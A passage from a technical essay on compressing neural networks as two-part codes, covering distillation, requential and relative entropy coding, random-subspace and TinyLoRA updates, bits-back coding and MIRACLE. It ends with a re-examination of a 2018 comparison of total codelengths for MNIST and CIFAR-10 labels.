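| Larger 11-layer student | 862,000 | 91.06% | 3.4 Mbits | 21 |
| Smaller 11-layer student | 250,000 | 89.01% | 1.0 Mbits | 6 |

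Even the smallest student would have to take less than 0.66 bits per weight to beat the uniform code.

On MNIST, an easier task, Romero and colleagues' student had about 30,000 weights, which take 120 kbits at 4 bits each, or 60% of the uniform code. Its test error was 1.9% after training on labels alone, 0.65% with soft outputs and 0.51% with hints as well. The teacher had 361,000 weights and an error of 0.55%.

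Most of the saving here comes from the small architecture, since the student takes 120 kbits whether or not it had a teacher. If the error rates on the 60,000 training labels were the same as on the test set, the teacher would prevent about 830 mistakes. If each mistake adds 10 bits to the encoded labels, that saves 8 kbits, much less than the 1.3 Mbits saved by encoding the student's weights instead of the teacher's.

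The teacher may not shorten the encoded labels if the student is large enough to fit them by itself. Hinton and colleagues' 800-unit student has 1.3 million weights, more than enough to memorise 60,000 labels. Distillation halved its errors on new images, but Alice is sending the training labels, and ordinary training minimises their codelength directly. She gains from a teacher when the student is so small or so deep that ordinary training fails to find good weights.

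Distillation can also make the network larger. To test whether networks need many layers, Ba and Caruana trained students with a single large hidden layer. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, such a student with 12 million weights had an error rate of 21.6%, against 21.9% for a network with three hidden layers and about as many weights. A shallow network of the same size trained on the original labels had an error rate of 23.1%. But on CIFAR-10, their students needed 54 to 70 million weights, far more than the convolutional networks they imitated, and kept one convolutional layer. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) found that the approach works less well on CIFAR-10 than on TIMIT, and that accurate students on CIFAR-10 need several convolutional layers.

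A speech recogniser shows how much distillation can save when there are many training labels. Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks, each with 85 million weights, on about 700 million short frames of speech with 14,000 possible labels. A uniform code for these labels takes about 9.6 Gbits. At 32 bits per weight, the ensemble takes 27 Gbits and a single network takes 2.7. The ensemble classified 61.1% of test frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for one ordinary network and 60.8% for one distilled network. Distillation therefore kept most of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy while reducing the bits needed for the parameters from almost three times the length of the uniform label code to less than a third of it. The uniform code is a weak baseline here because neighbouring frames often have the same label.

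### When a teacher helps a language model

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation beats ordinary training for language models. They used teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A temperature of 1 worked best, presumably because a language model is seldom sure of the next token, so its outputs are already soft.

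They fitted the student's loss L_S on real text with the formula

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N the number of student parameters and D the number of distillation tokens. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants. The last factor falls as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and with no limit on either, the student would reach the teacher's loss.

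The teacher's size and training affect the student only through L_T. Lowering L_T reduces the first term but raises the second, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, although in some runs the student had a lower loss than its teacher, which the formula doesn't allow.

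With enough text or computation, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation. Below a threshold that rises with the student's size, distillation was better if a teacher already existed or would have other uses. When the computation included training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was better at every compute budget.

Alice doesn't count computation, so she can use the best teacher, but she can also train the student without one for as long as she likes. The student's weights take the same number of bits either way. A teacher helps her mainly when she is short of fresh text to train on.

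### Sending a random sample

Bob could train the student himself if he had the teacher's outputs. But ten probabilities for every MNIST image, even at 4 bits each, would take 2.4 Mbits, twelve times the uniform code. Alice could instead send samples drawn from the teacher's probabilities, such as labels or pieces of text. Relative entropy coding sends samples in few bits by letting chance decide which sample Bob gets.

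Suppose that the teacher is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and the student is a fair coin. Bob knows only the student. If Alice flips the teacher's coin and encodes the result with the student's probabilities, she needs 1 bit per flip. Of this, 0.47 bits are the entropy of the teacher's coin. The rest is the KL divergence of the teacher Q from the student P:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

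Alice has to send the 0.47 bits only if Bob must get the exact flips she made. If any flips with the right probabilities will do, 0.53 bits per flip are enough in the limit of many flips, and no bits are needed when the two coins are the same.

To do this, Alice and Bob use their shared seed to generate the same long list of flips of the student's coin, and Alice sends a position in the list. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) compares this to finding a secret message in a book both sides own, so the sender only has to say where to look.

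The simplest way to choose the position is rejection sampling. Alice goes through the list, accepting every head and accepting each tail with probability 1/9, so the accepted flips are heads nine times out of ten. But this wastes bits, because she may reject a tail and then accept an identical one later. For a single flip, even the best code for the position takes 1.78 bits on average. If she chooses whole blocks of flips at once, the position takes about log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits per flip, where 1.8 is the largest ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

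The Poisson functional representation avoids this waste. It gives the entries in the list random arrival times, in increasing order. Alice divides each entry's time by its ratio Q/P and picks the entry with the smallest result. In the example, she divides the times of heads by 1.8 and those of tails by 0.2. Heads and tails each arrive at a rate of ½, so after the division they arrive at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first arrival is a head with probability 0.9. The chosen entry therefore has the teacher's probabilities, and it tends to be early in the list.

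Bob doesn't know the divergence, so he can't tell in advance how large the position will be. Alice therefore uses a universal code for whole numbers, the Elias delta code, which has short codewords for small numbers but works for any size. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, show that the expected length of her message is then at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits.

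The last two terms are overhead, which matters less when Alice sends many flips together:

| Flips in one message | KL divergence | Maximum expected length | Bits per flip | Entries to examine, about 2^KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 7.0 bits | 7.0 | 1 or 2 |
| 100 | 53 bits | 70 bits | 0.70 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | 5,310 bits | 5,340 bits | 0.534 | 10¹⁵⁹⁸ |

The last column is for ordered random coding, which is approximate, and exact methods take even longer. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) proves a lower bound on the running time of any method that picks from such a list. The bound depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities, and the logarithm of that ratio is never smaller than the KL divergence. For 100 flips the largest ratio is 1.8¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁵.

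Faster methods exist for special cases. To send a single number with some random error, Alice and Bob can draw a shared random offset between −½ and ½. Alice adds it to her number and sends the nearest whole number, and Bob subtracts the offset. He always gets her number plus an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. Flamich and Gündüz describe extensions to other kinds of random error in a single number, but no such method is known for a batch of text.

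### Requential coding, step by step

Qiu and colleagues use relative entropy coding to send a whole network as a record of its training. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the student's random starting weights, the training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a seed. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The current student and the seed determine a long list of possible training batches, for example pieces of text that the student generates.
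2. Alice compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for these batches and uses relative entropy coding to choose one. The chosen batch is a random sample from the teacher.
3. She sends its position in the list.
4. Bob generates the batch at that position. He can do so directly, without generating the earlier ones.
5. Both train their copies of the student on the batch, so the copies stay identical.

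After the last step, Bob has exactly the same student as Alice. He never needs the teacher, which can change from step to step. Alice usually trains the teacher on real data alongside the student. She can then use the student to encode the data, so the list of positions replaces the weights in the two-part code.

With teacher Qₜ and student Pₜ at step t, the expected parameter cost is at most

Σₜ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21] bits,

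where KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) is the divergence for the whole batch. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Nor does the entropy of the data, unlike in prequential coding, which sends the actual training data. A larger network takes more bits only if its teacher and student disagree more.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had described the method a few months earlier, with a smaller overhead of log₂(1 + KL) + 4 bits per step. That figure relies on a position code tuned to the divergence, which Bob doesn't know. The difference is negligible for large batches. Suppose a student with 100 million parameters takes 100 Mbits in total and trains on 2 billion tokens in batches of about half a million. Each of its roughly 3,800 steps then takes about 26,000 bits, and the overhead adds 35 bits, or about 0.1%.

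Finzi and colleagues also show how to estimate the parameters' codelength from a graph. If the teacher is close to the true distribution of the data, its divergence from the student is about the difference between their losses on real data. The codelength is then roughly the area between the two loss curves. A gap of 0.05 bits per token over 2 billion tokens gives the 100 Mbits in the example.

Most of Qiu and colleagues' students generate text or images, but Alice could send a classifier for MNIST in the same way. Bob already has the images, so the student would only have to propose labels for them.

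### Keeping the teacher close

The ideal teacher is only slightly ahead of the student, because each batch takes many bits to encode when the gap is large, and the student learns little when it is too small. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture, training settings and starting weights as the student, so the divergence between them starts at zero. They then shorten the code in two ways.

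The first is teacher smoothing. A network's weights fluctuate from one training step to the next, and the student would need extra bits to follow this noise. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample from a teacher whose weights are a moving average over recent steps, with the latest steps counting most. They also average the student's weights, and Bob can do the same.

The second is iso-loss projection. Two networks with the same loss can make different predictions, and each difference takes bits to send. At certain steps, Qiu and colleagues pause the student and reset the teacher to a copy of it. They train this copy on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher has had less time to drift away from the student, so the divergence between them is usually smaller. The pause takes no bits, because the student doesn't train during it. Qiu and colleagues do this at step 100,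 then at step 150, and so on, with each interval 1.5 times as long as the one before.

Iso-loss projection uses a lot of extra data. Qiu and colleagues trained students on 2 billion tokens, but allowed the teachers up to 5 billion tokens of real data in two experiments and 20 billion in the third. Alice can use as much data as she likes without lengthening her message, but a fair comparison with another training method has to count the teachers' data.

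### Measured codelengths

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with about 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens. They trained one model on web text character by character, another on web text in the usual tokens, and a third on small greyscale images pixel by pixel. They compared the codelengths with those for 4-bit weights, generously assuming that rounding to 4 bits does no damage. Requential coding gave shorter codes on all three datasets, by a wide margin for the character-level text and the images. The divergence per token was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than the teacher's own loss per token.

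For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computation, requential coding takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less as the models grow. In the quantisation experiments of Lifar and colleagues, rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 1 bit per weight added about 3 bits per token to the encoded text. But Llama had trained on far more text per parameter, so its weights may well contain more information. Requential coding would also need more bits after longer training, because each step adds to the message.

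Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on the character-level text and the images, and models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the tokenised text. They measured each model's codelength when it reached the final loss of the smallest model.

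Large models learn more from each token, so they reach the target early in training, when the message is still short. A fully trained large model isn't necessarily simpler than a small one. When models train on 20 tokens per parameter, total codelength still grows with model size, though more slowly than the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the saving comes from the extra computation Bob does for a larger model. They think small models might compress further if a large model helped to encode their training data.

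Ensembles gave a similar result. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four or eight students, each with 77 million parameters, all on the same batches and with the same teacher. The average of the students' predictions determined the list of possible batches, so one sequence of positions was enough to send the whole ensemble. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. If Alice sent the weights instead, eight students would take eight times as many bits as one.

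The codelength also depends on what there is to learn. Among models trained on 5 billion tokens each, those trained on random or endlessly repeating strings had very short codes, those trained on images had much longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so the teacher's predictions never become much better than the student's. Each model saw its data only once, because a model that saw random strings repeatedly might have begun to memorise them.

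### Encoding time and other limits

Qiu and colleagues drew the training batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, without actually sending any of these networks. To send the one in the 100-Mbit example, Alice would have to examine about 2^26,000 batches at every step. Drawing the batches this way gives the student the same kind of training as the real procedure would. It takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 1.3 times if the teacher already exists. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding in practice.

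The measured lengths are also upper bounds on averages, and a particular message could be longer. Qiu and colleagues calculated that, for a 100-million-parameter model, chance variation in the length was below 1% of the total with 99% probability. The calculation assumes the exact method, with no limit on the number of batches Alice examines, so it shows that short messages exist but doesn't give her a practical way to find them.

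Alice can save time by splitting each batch into small blocks and choosing them one at a time, but the overhead then applies to every block. The table shows the effect on the 100-Mbit example if the divergence stayed at 0.05 bits per token.

| Tokens per block | Bits per parameter | Encoding time, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 23 times |
| 200 | 2.2 | 700 times |
| 400 | 1.7 | 700,000 times |
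| Whole batch | 1.0 | impossible |

With blocks of 100 tokens, Alice could send such a network in practice, but she would lose most of the advantage over 4-bit weights. Bob's work is about the same as ordinary training whatever the block size, whereas quantised weights are ready to use almost as soon as they arrive. Bob's computer must also reproduce every training step exactly, because a small rounding difference could change the student's later proposals, and the positions would then point to the wrong batches.

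Requential coding also can't compress a finished network exactly. Alice can use the network as a teacher, but Bob then gets a student that imitates it. This is no worse in principle than pruning or rounding, which also give Bob a slightly different network. In practice, though, Alice has to train the student to find out how long the message will be, whereas she can round finished weights directly.

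The message also contains information that the student later forgets. If the student learns something in the first thousand steps and loses it in the next thousand, its bits stay in the message, because Bob has to repeat all the steps in order. The codelength can therefore only grow during training, even if the network becomes simpler. Qiu and colleagues consider this an open problem, and solving it could make the codes considerably shorter. Relative entropy coding can also send a random sample of the final weights, which avoids recording the training.

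## Random subspaces and random weight samples

Requential coding uses the shared seed to generate candidate training data. Alice and Bob can also use it to generate candidate weights, so Bob doesn't have to repeat any training. If both generate the same small random subspace, Alice can train inside it and send only her coordinates. If both generate the same long list of complete networks, she can send the position of a good one.

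### Coordinates in a random subspace

Suppose that a network has D weights. From the seed, Alice and Bob generate the same random starting weights θ₀ and the same random matrix P, with D rows and a much smaller number d of columns. Alice then restricts the weights to

θ = θ₀ + P z,

where z is a list of d coordinates. She starts with every coordinate at zero and trains as usual, except that each step changes z instead of θ. Every coordinate moves all D weights at once, in a fixed random direction. At the end she sends z, and Bob computes θ.

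*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) used this method to measure how hard a task is. Its simplest example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The loss is zero when the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions, which a random subspace almost surely meets once the subspace has ten dimensions. Alice can then send ten numbers instead of 1,000.

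The good weights of a real network don't form a flat set, so Li and colleagues raised d until training succeeded. They defined success as reaching 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained network, and called the smallest successful d the intrinsic dimension. Blier and Ollivier turned the LeNet figures into codelengths by counting 32 bits per coordinate, and the table uses the same conversion for the other networks.

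| Dataset and network | Weights | Coordinates | Parameter cost | Multiple of the uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 9.28 kbits | 0.05 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 24 kbits | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 92.8 kbits | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 288 kbits | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 16 Mbits | over 1.2 |

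A pruning mask gets longer with every weight in the original network, but a random-subspace code hardly grows. Across 20 fully connected networks for MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of 1.33. The code's length depends much more on the task. Balancing an inverted pendulum took 4 coordinates, and in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to satisfy a differential equation reached their usual loss with 10.

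The table leaves out the encoded labels, which take many bits at these accuracies. The accuracy threshold was about 90% on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier list 70%, but Li and colleagues' LeNet baseline was 58%, so the threshold was about 52%. Suppose Alice gives the predicted class a probability equal to the network's accuracy and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes. If the network is equally accurate on the training set, the labels take about 47 kbits for MNIST and 126 kbits for CIFAR-10. The MNIST total is then 56 kbits, compared with 199 for the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 total is 219 kbits, or 184 at 70% accuracy, and both exceed the uniform code's 166. Using the network's own probabilities might shorten the code somewhat.

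Storing each coordinate in 32 bits is wasteful, as an experiment with random labels shows. Li and colleagues needed 190,000 coordinates to memorise 90% of the random labels for 50,000 MNIST images. At 32 bits each, the coordinates take up 122 bits per label, while a label contains only 3.3 bits of information.

### Rounding the coordinates

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, rounded the coordinates to a few shared values. They trained the values together with the coordinates, using straight-through gradients, and then applied arithmetic coding, a form of entropy coding that can spend a fraction of a bit on a symbol. With L shared values, the message takes at most

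d · H(p) + L (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

with the first term and the logarithm rounded up. Here p lists how often each value occurs and H(p) is its entropy. The middle term pays for the shared values, at 16 bits each, and for their frequencies.

For MNIST they used 1,000 coordinates and seven values. The coordinates take at most 2.8 kbits, and the values and their frequencies take 182 bits. They report a total of about 3.1 kbits, including a few bits to name the settings they had searched over. This is a third of the length of Li and colleagues' 290 full-precision coordinates, even though it covers more than three times as many.

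For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues encoded a network's 3,500 coordinates in about 10 kbits. They chose this network because it gave the best guarantee about errors on new images. A different network gave the shortest total, which was 8.6 kilobytes (about 70 kbits) including the encoded labels. That is a compression ratio of 0.42, so a two-part code can beat the uniform code on CIFAR-10.

They also replaced the subspace with pruning and left the rest of the method unchanged. The MNIST network then took 6.5 kilobytes instead of 0.4, and the CIFAR-10 network took 57.8 instead of 1.2. The CIFAR-10 comparison is somewhat unfair to pruning. That network has about 63,000 weights, and they could remove only 52% of them before accuracy fell sharply, so 57.8 kilobytes is about 16 bits per remaining weight. Seven shared values and an ideally coded mask would take about 5 bits per remaining weight, but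 that code would still be about 15 times as long as the subspace code.

Pruning looks better if we count parameters instead of bits. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), pruned and retrained networks often reached a low loss with fewer non-zero weights than the number of coordinates a random subspace needed. But Alice would still have to send the mask, which can easily take more bits than the rounded values. The paper also notes that the measured dimension depends on the optimiser and on how much extra loss one tolerates, so it isn't a fixed property of the task.

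The matrix P takes no bits, but both sides have to compute with it. For a network with 60 million weights and 600,000 coordinates, Li and colleagues estimated that multiplying by an ordinary random matrix would take more than an hour per training step. A structured random matrix reduced this to 0.8 seconds.

### Updates to a shared base model

If Alice and Bob both have a pretrained network, they can use its weights as θ₀, and Alice sends only the change. Lotfi and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 with 3,000 coordinates, which took about 1.0 kilobyte. The network trained from scratch took slightly more, although it was much smaller.

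Everything left out of the message length must predate the labels, including the base model. If the base model's training data included the labels, or close copies of the examples, Bob already has part of the message. This is hard to rule out for language models, which are trained on much of the public internet.

Engineers already send language models as small changes to a base model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W by

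W′ = W + AB,

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B have 8,192 between them when r = 1. Over a whole model this still adds up. The smallest LoRA update for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million numbers, or 48 Mbits at 16 bits each.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

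W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. Bob can compute them from W and generate the random matrices P₁ to P_u from the seed. Alice sends only the numbers v₁ to v_u, so this is a random subspace code inside a subspace that the base model determines. Layers can share the same numbers, so an update can consist of a single parameter.

In one paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. An update of 13 numbers, or 208 bits, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. However, another table in the paper lists an accuracy of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the same model before this training, so the size of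 the gain may depend a lot on how the test was run. Across six mathematics tests, 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, 13 numbers gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. They argue that a written solution contains many details that don't matter for getting the answer right, and the model has to store them all to imitate it. Checking an answer provides at most one bit, so with 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the model received at most 90 kbits from these checks. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why LoRA at the lowest ranks can match full training in reinforcement learning, as John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported for rank 1 in 2025.

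The 208 bits change what the model does, but they don't contain the knowledge of how to solve the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already contains this knowledge and that the update mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They also mention that Qwen may have been trained on similar problems. With Llama models, it took about ten times as many numbers to reach the same performance. The 208 bits also encode only the parameter update. To send the written solutions, Alice would also have to encode them with the updated model, and reinforcement learning doesn't minimise the length of that code.

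*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) combines TinyLoRA updates with distillation and rounding, because the researchers needed a short code to prove that a model works on new problems. They first trained a teacher with a large LoRA update. A student with a TinyLoRA update then learned from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own solutions, and they rounded each number in the student's update to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits. On average, the student's update compressed to a size 14,796 times smaller than the teacher's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

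Morris and colleagues had found the opposite, that 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones for a given number of bytes. They seem to have trained the 16-bit numbers at that precision, where small updates can get lost, whereas Zhu and colleagues rounded the numbers after training. If that explains the difference, Alice should train at high precision and round afterwards.

### Getting bits back

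With all these codes, Alice sends Bob one particular set of weights. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp argued that she can save bits if she doesn't mind which of many good networks he receives.

Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the code that Alice and Bob agreed on, and 64 neighbouring values predict the labels about equally well. Sending one value takes 10 bits. Since any of the 64 will do, Alice can use six bits of an email she wants to send Bob anyway to pick one. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. With the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find the same 64 values and see which one she picked, which gives him six bits of the email. The net length of the weight is therefore 10 − 6 = 4 bits.

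If the grid were four times as fine, the weight would take 12 bits and Bob would recover 8, for the same net length of 4 bits. Alice therefore no longer has to decide how precisely to send the weight.

In general, Alice trains a distribution q over good weights, and she and Bob share a prior p. Naming a sample from q with a code based on p takes −log₂ p(w) bits on average over q, and Bob gets back the entropy of q. The difference is the KL divergence, so the total is

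KL(q‖p) + E_{w∼q} [ − Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ) ],

where E_{w∼q} is the average over weights drawn from q. This is the variational code, whose length Blier and Ollivier minimised in their experiment with fake labels. For a given prior, it is shortest when q is the Bayesian posterior, which weights every network by its prior probability times the probability it gives the labels. Training usually restricts q to independent bell curves, one per weight, so the code is longer than it could be.

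Ordinary pruning and rounding can't achieve this saving because they produce one fixed network, which amounts to a q with all its probability on a single point. Such a q has no entropy, so Bob gets no bits back. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, add that drawing random weights first and entropy-coding them afterwards doesn't help either, because Alice must then encode the exact weights she drew.

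In the example, rounding to a grid of 16 values would also take 4 bits. By the one-weight formula from the quantisation section, the best bell curve q for a weight with curvature h and n labels has variance 1/(nh), and the total is only 0.255 bits shorter than with the best grid. But Bob has to know the best grid step for every weight, whereas he can decode a random sample without knowing q. Random samples can therefore give each weight its own precision without sending Bob anything extra, and most of their advantage over rounding probably comes from this.

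### MIRACLE

Bits-back coding needs a second message, and Bob must have the labels to recover it. That suits Alice, but not an engineer who wants to store only a network on a phone. Havasi and colleagues reached nearly the same length for the weights alone with a method called MIRACLE, which applies relative entropy coding to weights:

1. Alice trains q to predict the labels well while keeping KL(q‖p) within a budget.
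2. She uses the shared seed to draw 2^KL candidates from p, with the divergence in bits.
3. She gives each candidate a score of q(w)/p(w) and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to its score.
4. She sends the candidate's position in the list, which takes KL(q‖p) bits.
5. Bob generates the candidate at that position.

The chosen weights follow q only approximately, because the list is finite. Havasi and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the error is small with somewhat more than 2^KL candidates and can be large with fewer. They used exactly 2^KL and still got good networks. They also show that no method can use fewer bits on average if q averaged over all possible datasets equals p.

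As in requential coding, one long search is impossible, so Alice splits the weights randomly into blocks and gives each a small bit budget. Twenty bits per block allow about a million candidates, and a 24-kbit message for LeNet-5 needs about 1,200 blocks. After choosing the weights in one block, she fixes them and briefly retrains the rest, so later blocks can make up for an unlucky choice. GPTQ corrects its rounding errors in a similar way. Havasi and colleagues also made some randomly chosen weights share values, which shortened the code by a factor of about 1.5.

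In the table, Bayesian Compression is a method Louizos, Ullrich and Welling published in 2017. The bits-back argument inspired it, but it ends with one fixed set of weights. The last column compares the number of bits needed for the parameters alone with the length of the uniform code.

| Network | Method | Size | Test error | Multiple of the uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% | 69 |
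| | Deep Compression | 44 kB | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| | Bayesian Compression | 2.3 kB | 1.0% | 0.09 |
| | MIRACLE, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% | 0.12 |
| | MIRACLE, smallest | 1.52 kB | 0.96% | 0.06 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% | 2,900 |
| | Bayesian Compression | 525 kB | 9.2% | 25 |
| | MIRACLE, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% | 18 |
| | MIRACLE, smallest | 135 kB | 10.0% | 6.5 |

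On MNIST, the smallest network takes about 12 kbits. If its error rate on the training labels was also about 1%, encoding those labels with a fixed confidence would add about 7 kbits. The total would be about a tenth of the length of the uniform code.

The smallest VGG-16 takes only 0.07 bits per weight, but its code is still far too long for Alice, who has just 50,000 labels to send. Going from 384 to 135 kilobytes saves 2 Mbits, which is twelve times the length of the uniform code. Here too, Alice should accept many more errors or start from a smaller network.

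Later work has made MIRACLE faster to train without shortening its messages. Havasi and colleagues controlled the divergence with a penalty that they adjusted throughout training. Lin, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Minimal Random Code Learning with Mean-KL Parameterization*, instead gave each weight a share of a fixed divergence budget, so the total matches the budget from the start. This cut the training steps for LeNet-5 from 200,000 to 100,000. The table shows average test errors over ten runs, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.08 percentage points.

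| Compression factor | Original method | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | 0.82% | 0.77% |
| 833 | 0.79% | 0.87% |
| 1,111 | 0.87% | 0.96% |

At a compression factor of 555, the original method's error is higher here than the 0.69% that Havasi and colleagues reported, and halving the message length hardly changes it. Alice therefore loses little accuracy on MNIST by choosing the smallest of these networks.

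Lin and colleagues also set weights to zero after compression, beginning with those whose bell curves were highest at zero. With the fixed budget, the network was still nearly 90% accurate after losing 90% of its weights. The original version's accuracy fell almost to chance after it lost half.

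## Total codelengths for image labels

Most of the sizes in the previous sections cover only the weights. Alice also has to encode the labels, and the total determines whether the network was worth sending. In 2018 Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the same labels and concluded that network compression cannot beat the uniform code. Their comparison contains some mistakes, and other codes are much shorter than the ones they listed. Compressed networks beat the uniform code on MNIST and on ImageNet, which their comparison left out. On CIFAR-10, the only weight codes that beat the uniform code seem to produce rather inaccurate networks.

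### The 2018 comparison

| Code | MNIST | Ratio | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 kbits | 1 | 10% | 166 kbits | 1 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | > 8.6 Mbits | > 45 | 98.4% | > 428 Mbits | > 2,500 | 92.9% |
| Network compression | > 400 kbits | > 2 | 98.4% | > 14 Mbits | > 83 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | > 9.28 kbits | > 0.05 | 90% | > 92.8 kbits | > 0.56 | 70% |
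| Variational | 22.2 kbits | 0.11 | 98.2% | 89.0 kbits | 0.54 | 66.5% |

The original table also has a row for prequential coding, which sends no weights and gave the shortest totals.

The rows marked ">" leave out the bits needed to encode the labels. Blier and Ollivier took these sizes from other papers, which didn't always report the final loss, so the figures include only the bits for the weights. Each figure is therefore a lower bound on the total for that network and code.

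The variational row includes both parts. Blier and Ollivier trained several networks and picked the one with the shortest total codelength. It was smaller and less accurate than the one they would have picked for accuracy. They also measured accuracy with weights drawn at random from the trained distribution. Using the average weights would probably have given fewer errors, but they wanted to test the model that the code uses.

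### Mistakes in the comparison

The most important mistake is in the network compression row for MNIST, which gives 400 kbits. Blier and Ollivier cite Deep Compression, where the network with 98.4% accuracy is LeNet-300-100. Han and colleagues compressed it to 27 kilobytes, or 216 kbits, which is only about 1.1 times the uniform code. Their other MNIST network, LeNet-5, takes 44 kilobytes, or 352 kbits, and is 99.3% accurate. Neither size matches the 400 kbits, and it isn't clear where that figure came from.

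The paper also gives two codelengths for the variational code on MNIST. One table lists 22.2 kbits with 98.2% accuracy, while the text and a second table give 24.1 kbits with 95.5%. The two results may come from different networks. For CIFAR-10 the codelength is always 89.0 kbits, but the accuracy is 66.5% in one place and 61.6% in another. According to the main text, small convolutional networks gave the shortest variational codes, but according to an appendix, fully connected networks did. These discrepancies change the ratios by at most 0.01.

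For the random subspace on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 0.56 in the table and 0.05 in an appendix. Dividing 92.8 by 166 gives 0.56. The 0.05 is probably the MNIST ratio, repeated from the preceding paragraph.

The CIFAR-10 figure for network compression is correct, but it comes from an unpruned network. Its weights are all +1 or −1, so each takes one bit instead of 32. The network has about 13.4 million weights, so even if encoding the labels took no bits, it would have to use 0.012 bits per weight to match the uniform code.

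### Data cost from the error rate

We can estimate the missing data costs from the networks' error rates. Alice and Bob treat the network's most probable class as a guess. For each image, Alice tells Bob whether the guess is right, and if it is wrong, which of the other K − 1 classes is correct. If a share e of the guesses is wrong, an ideal code needs

n [H(e) + e log₂(K − 1)] bits,

where H is the binary entropy. Alice must also send e, which takes about 16 bits for MNIST.

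LeNet-300-100 has a test error of 1.58%. Telling Bob which of the network's guesses are right takes 0.117 bits per image, and correcting the wrong ones adds an average of 0.050 bits per image. The total for 60,000 labels is about 10 kbits. Adding the 216 kbits for the weights gives 226 kbits, which is 1.13 times the length of the uniform code.

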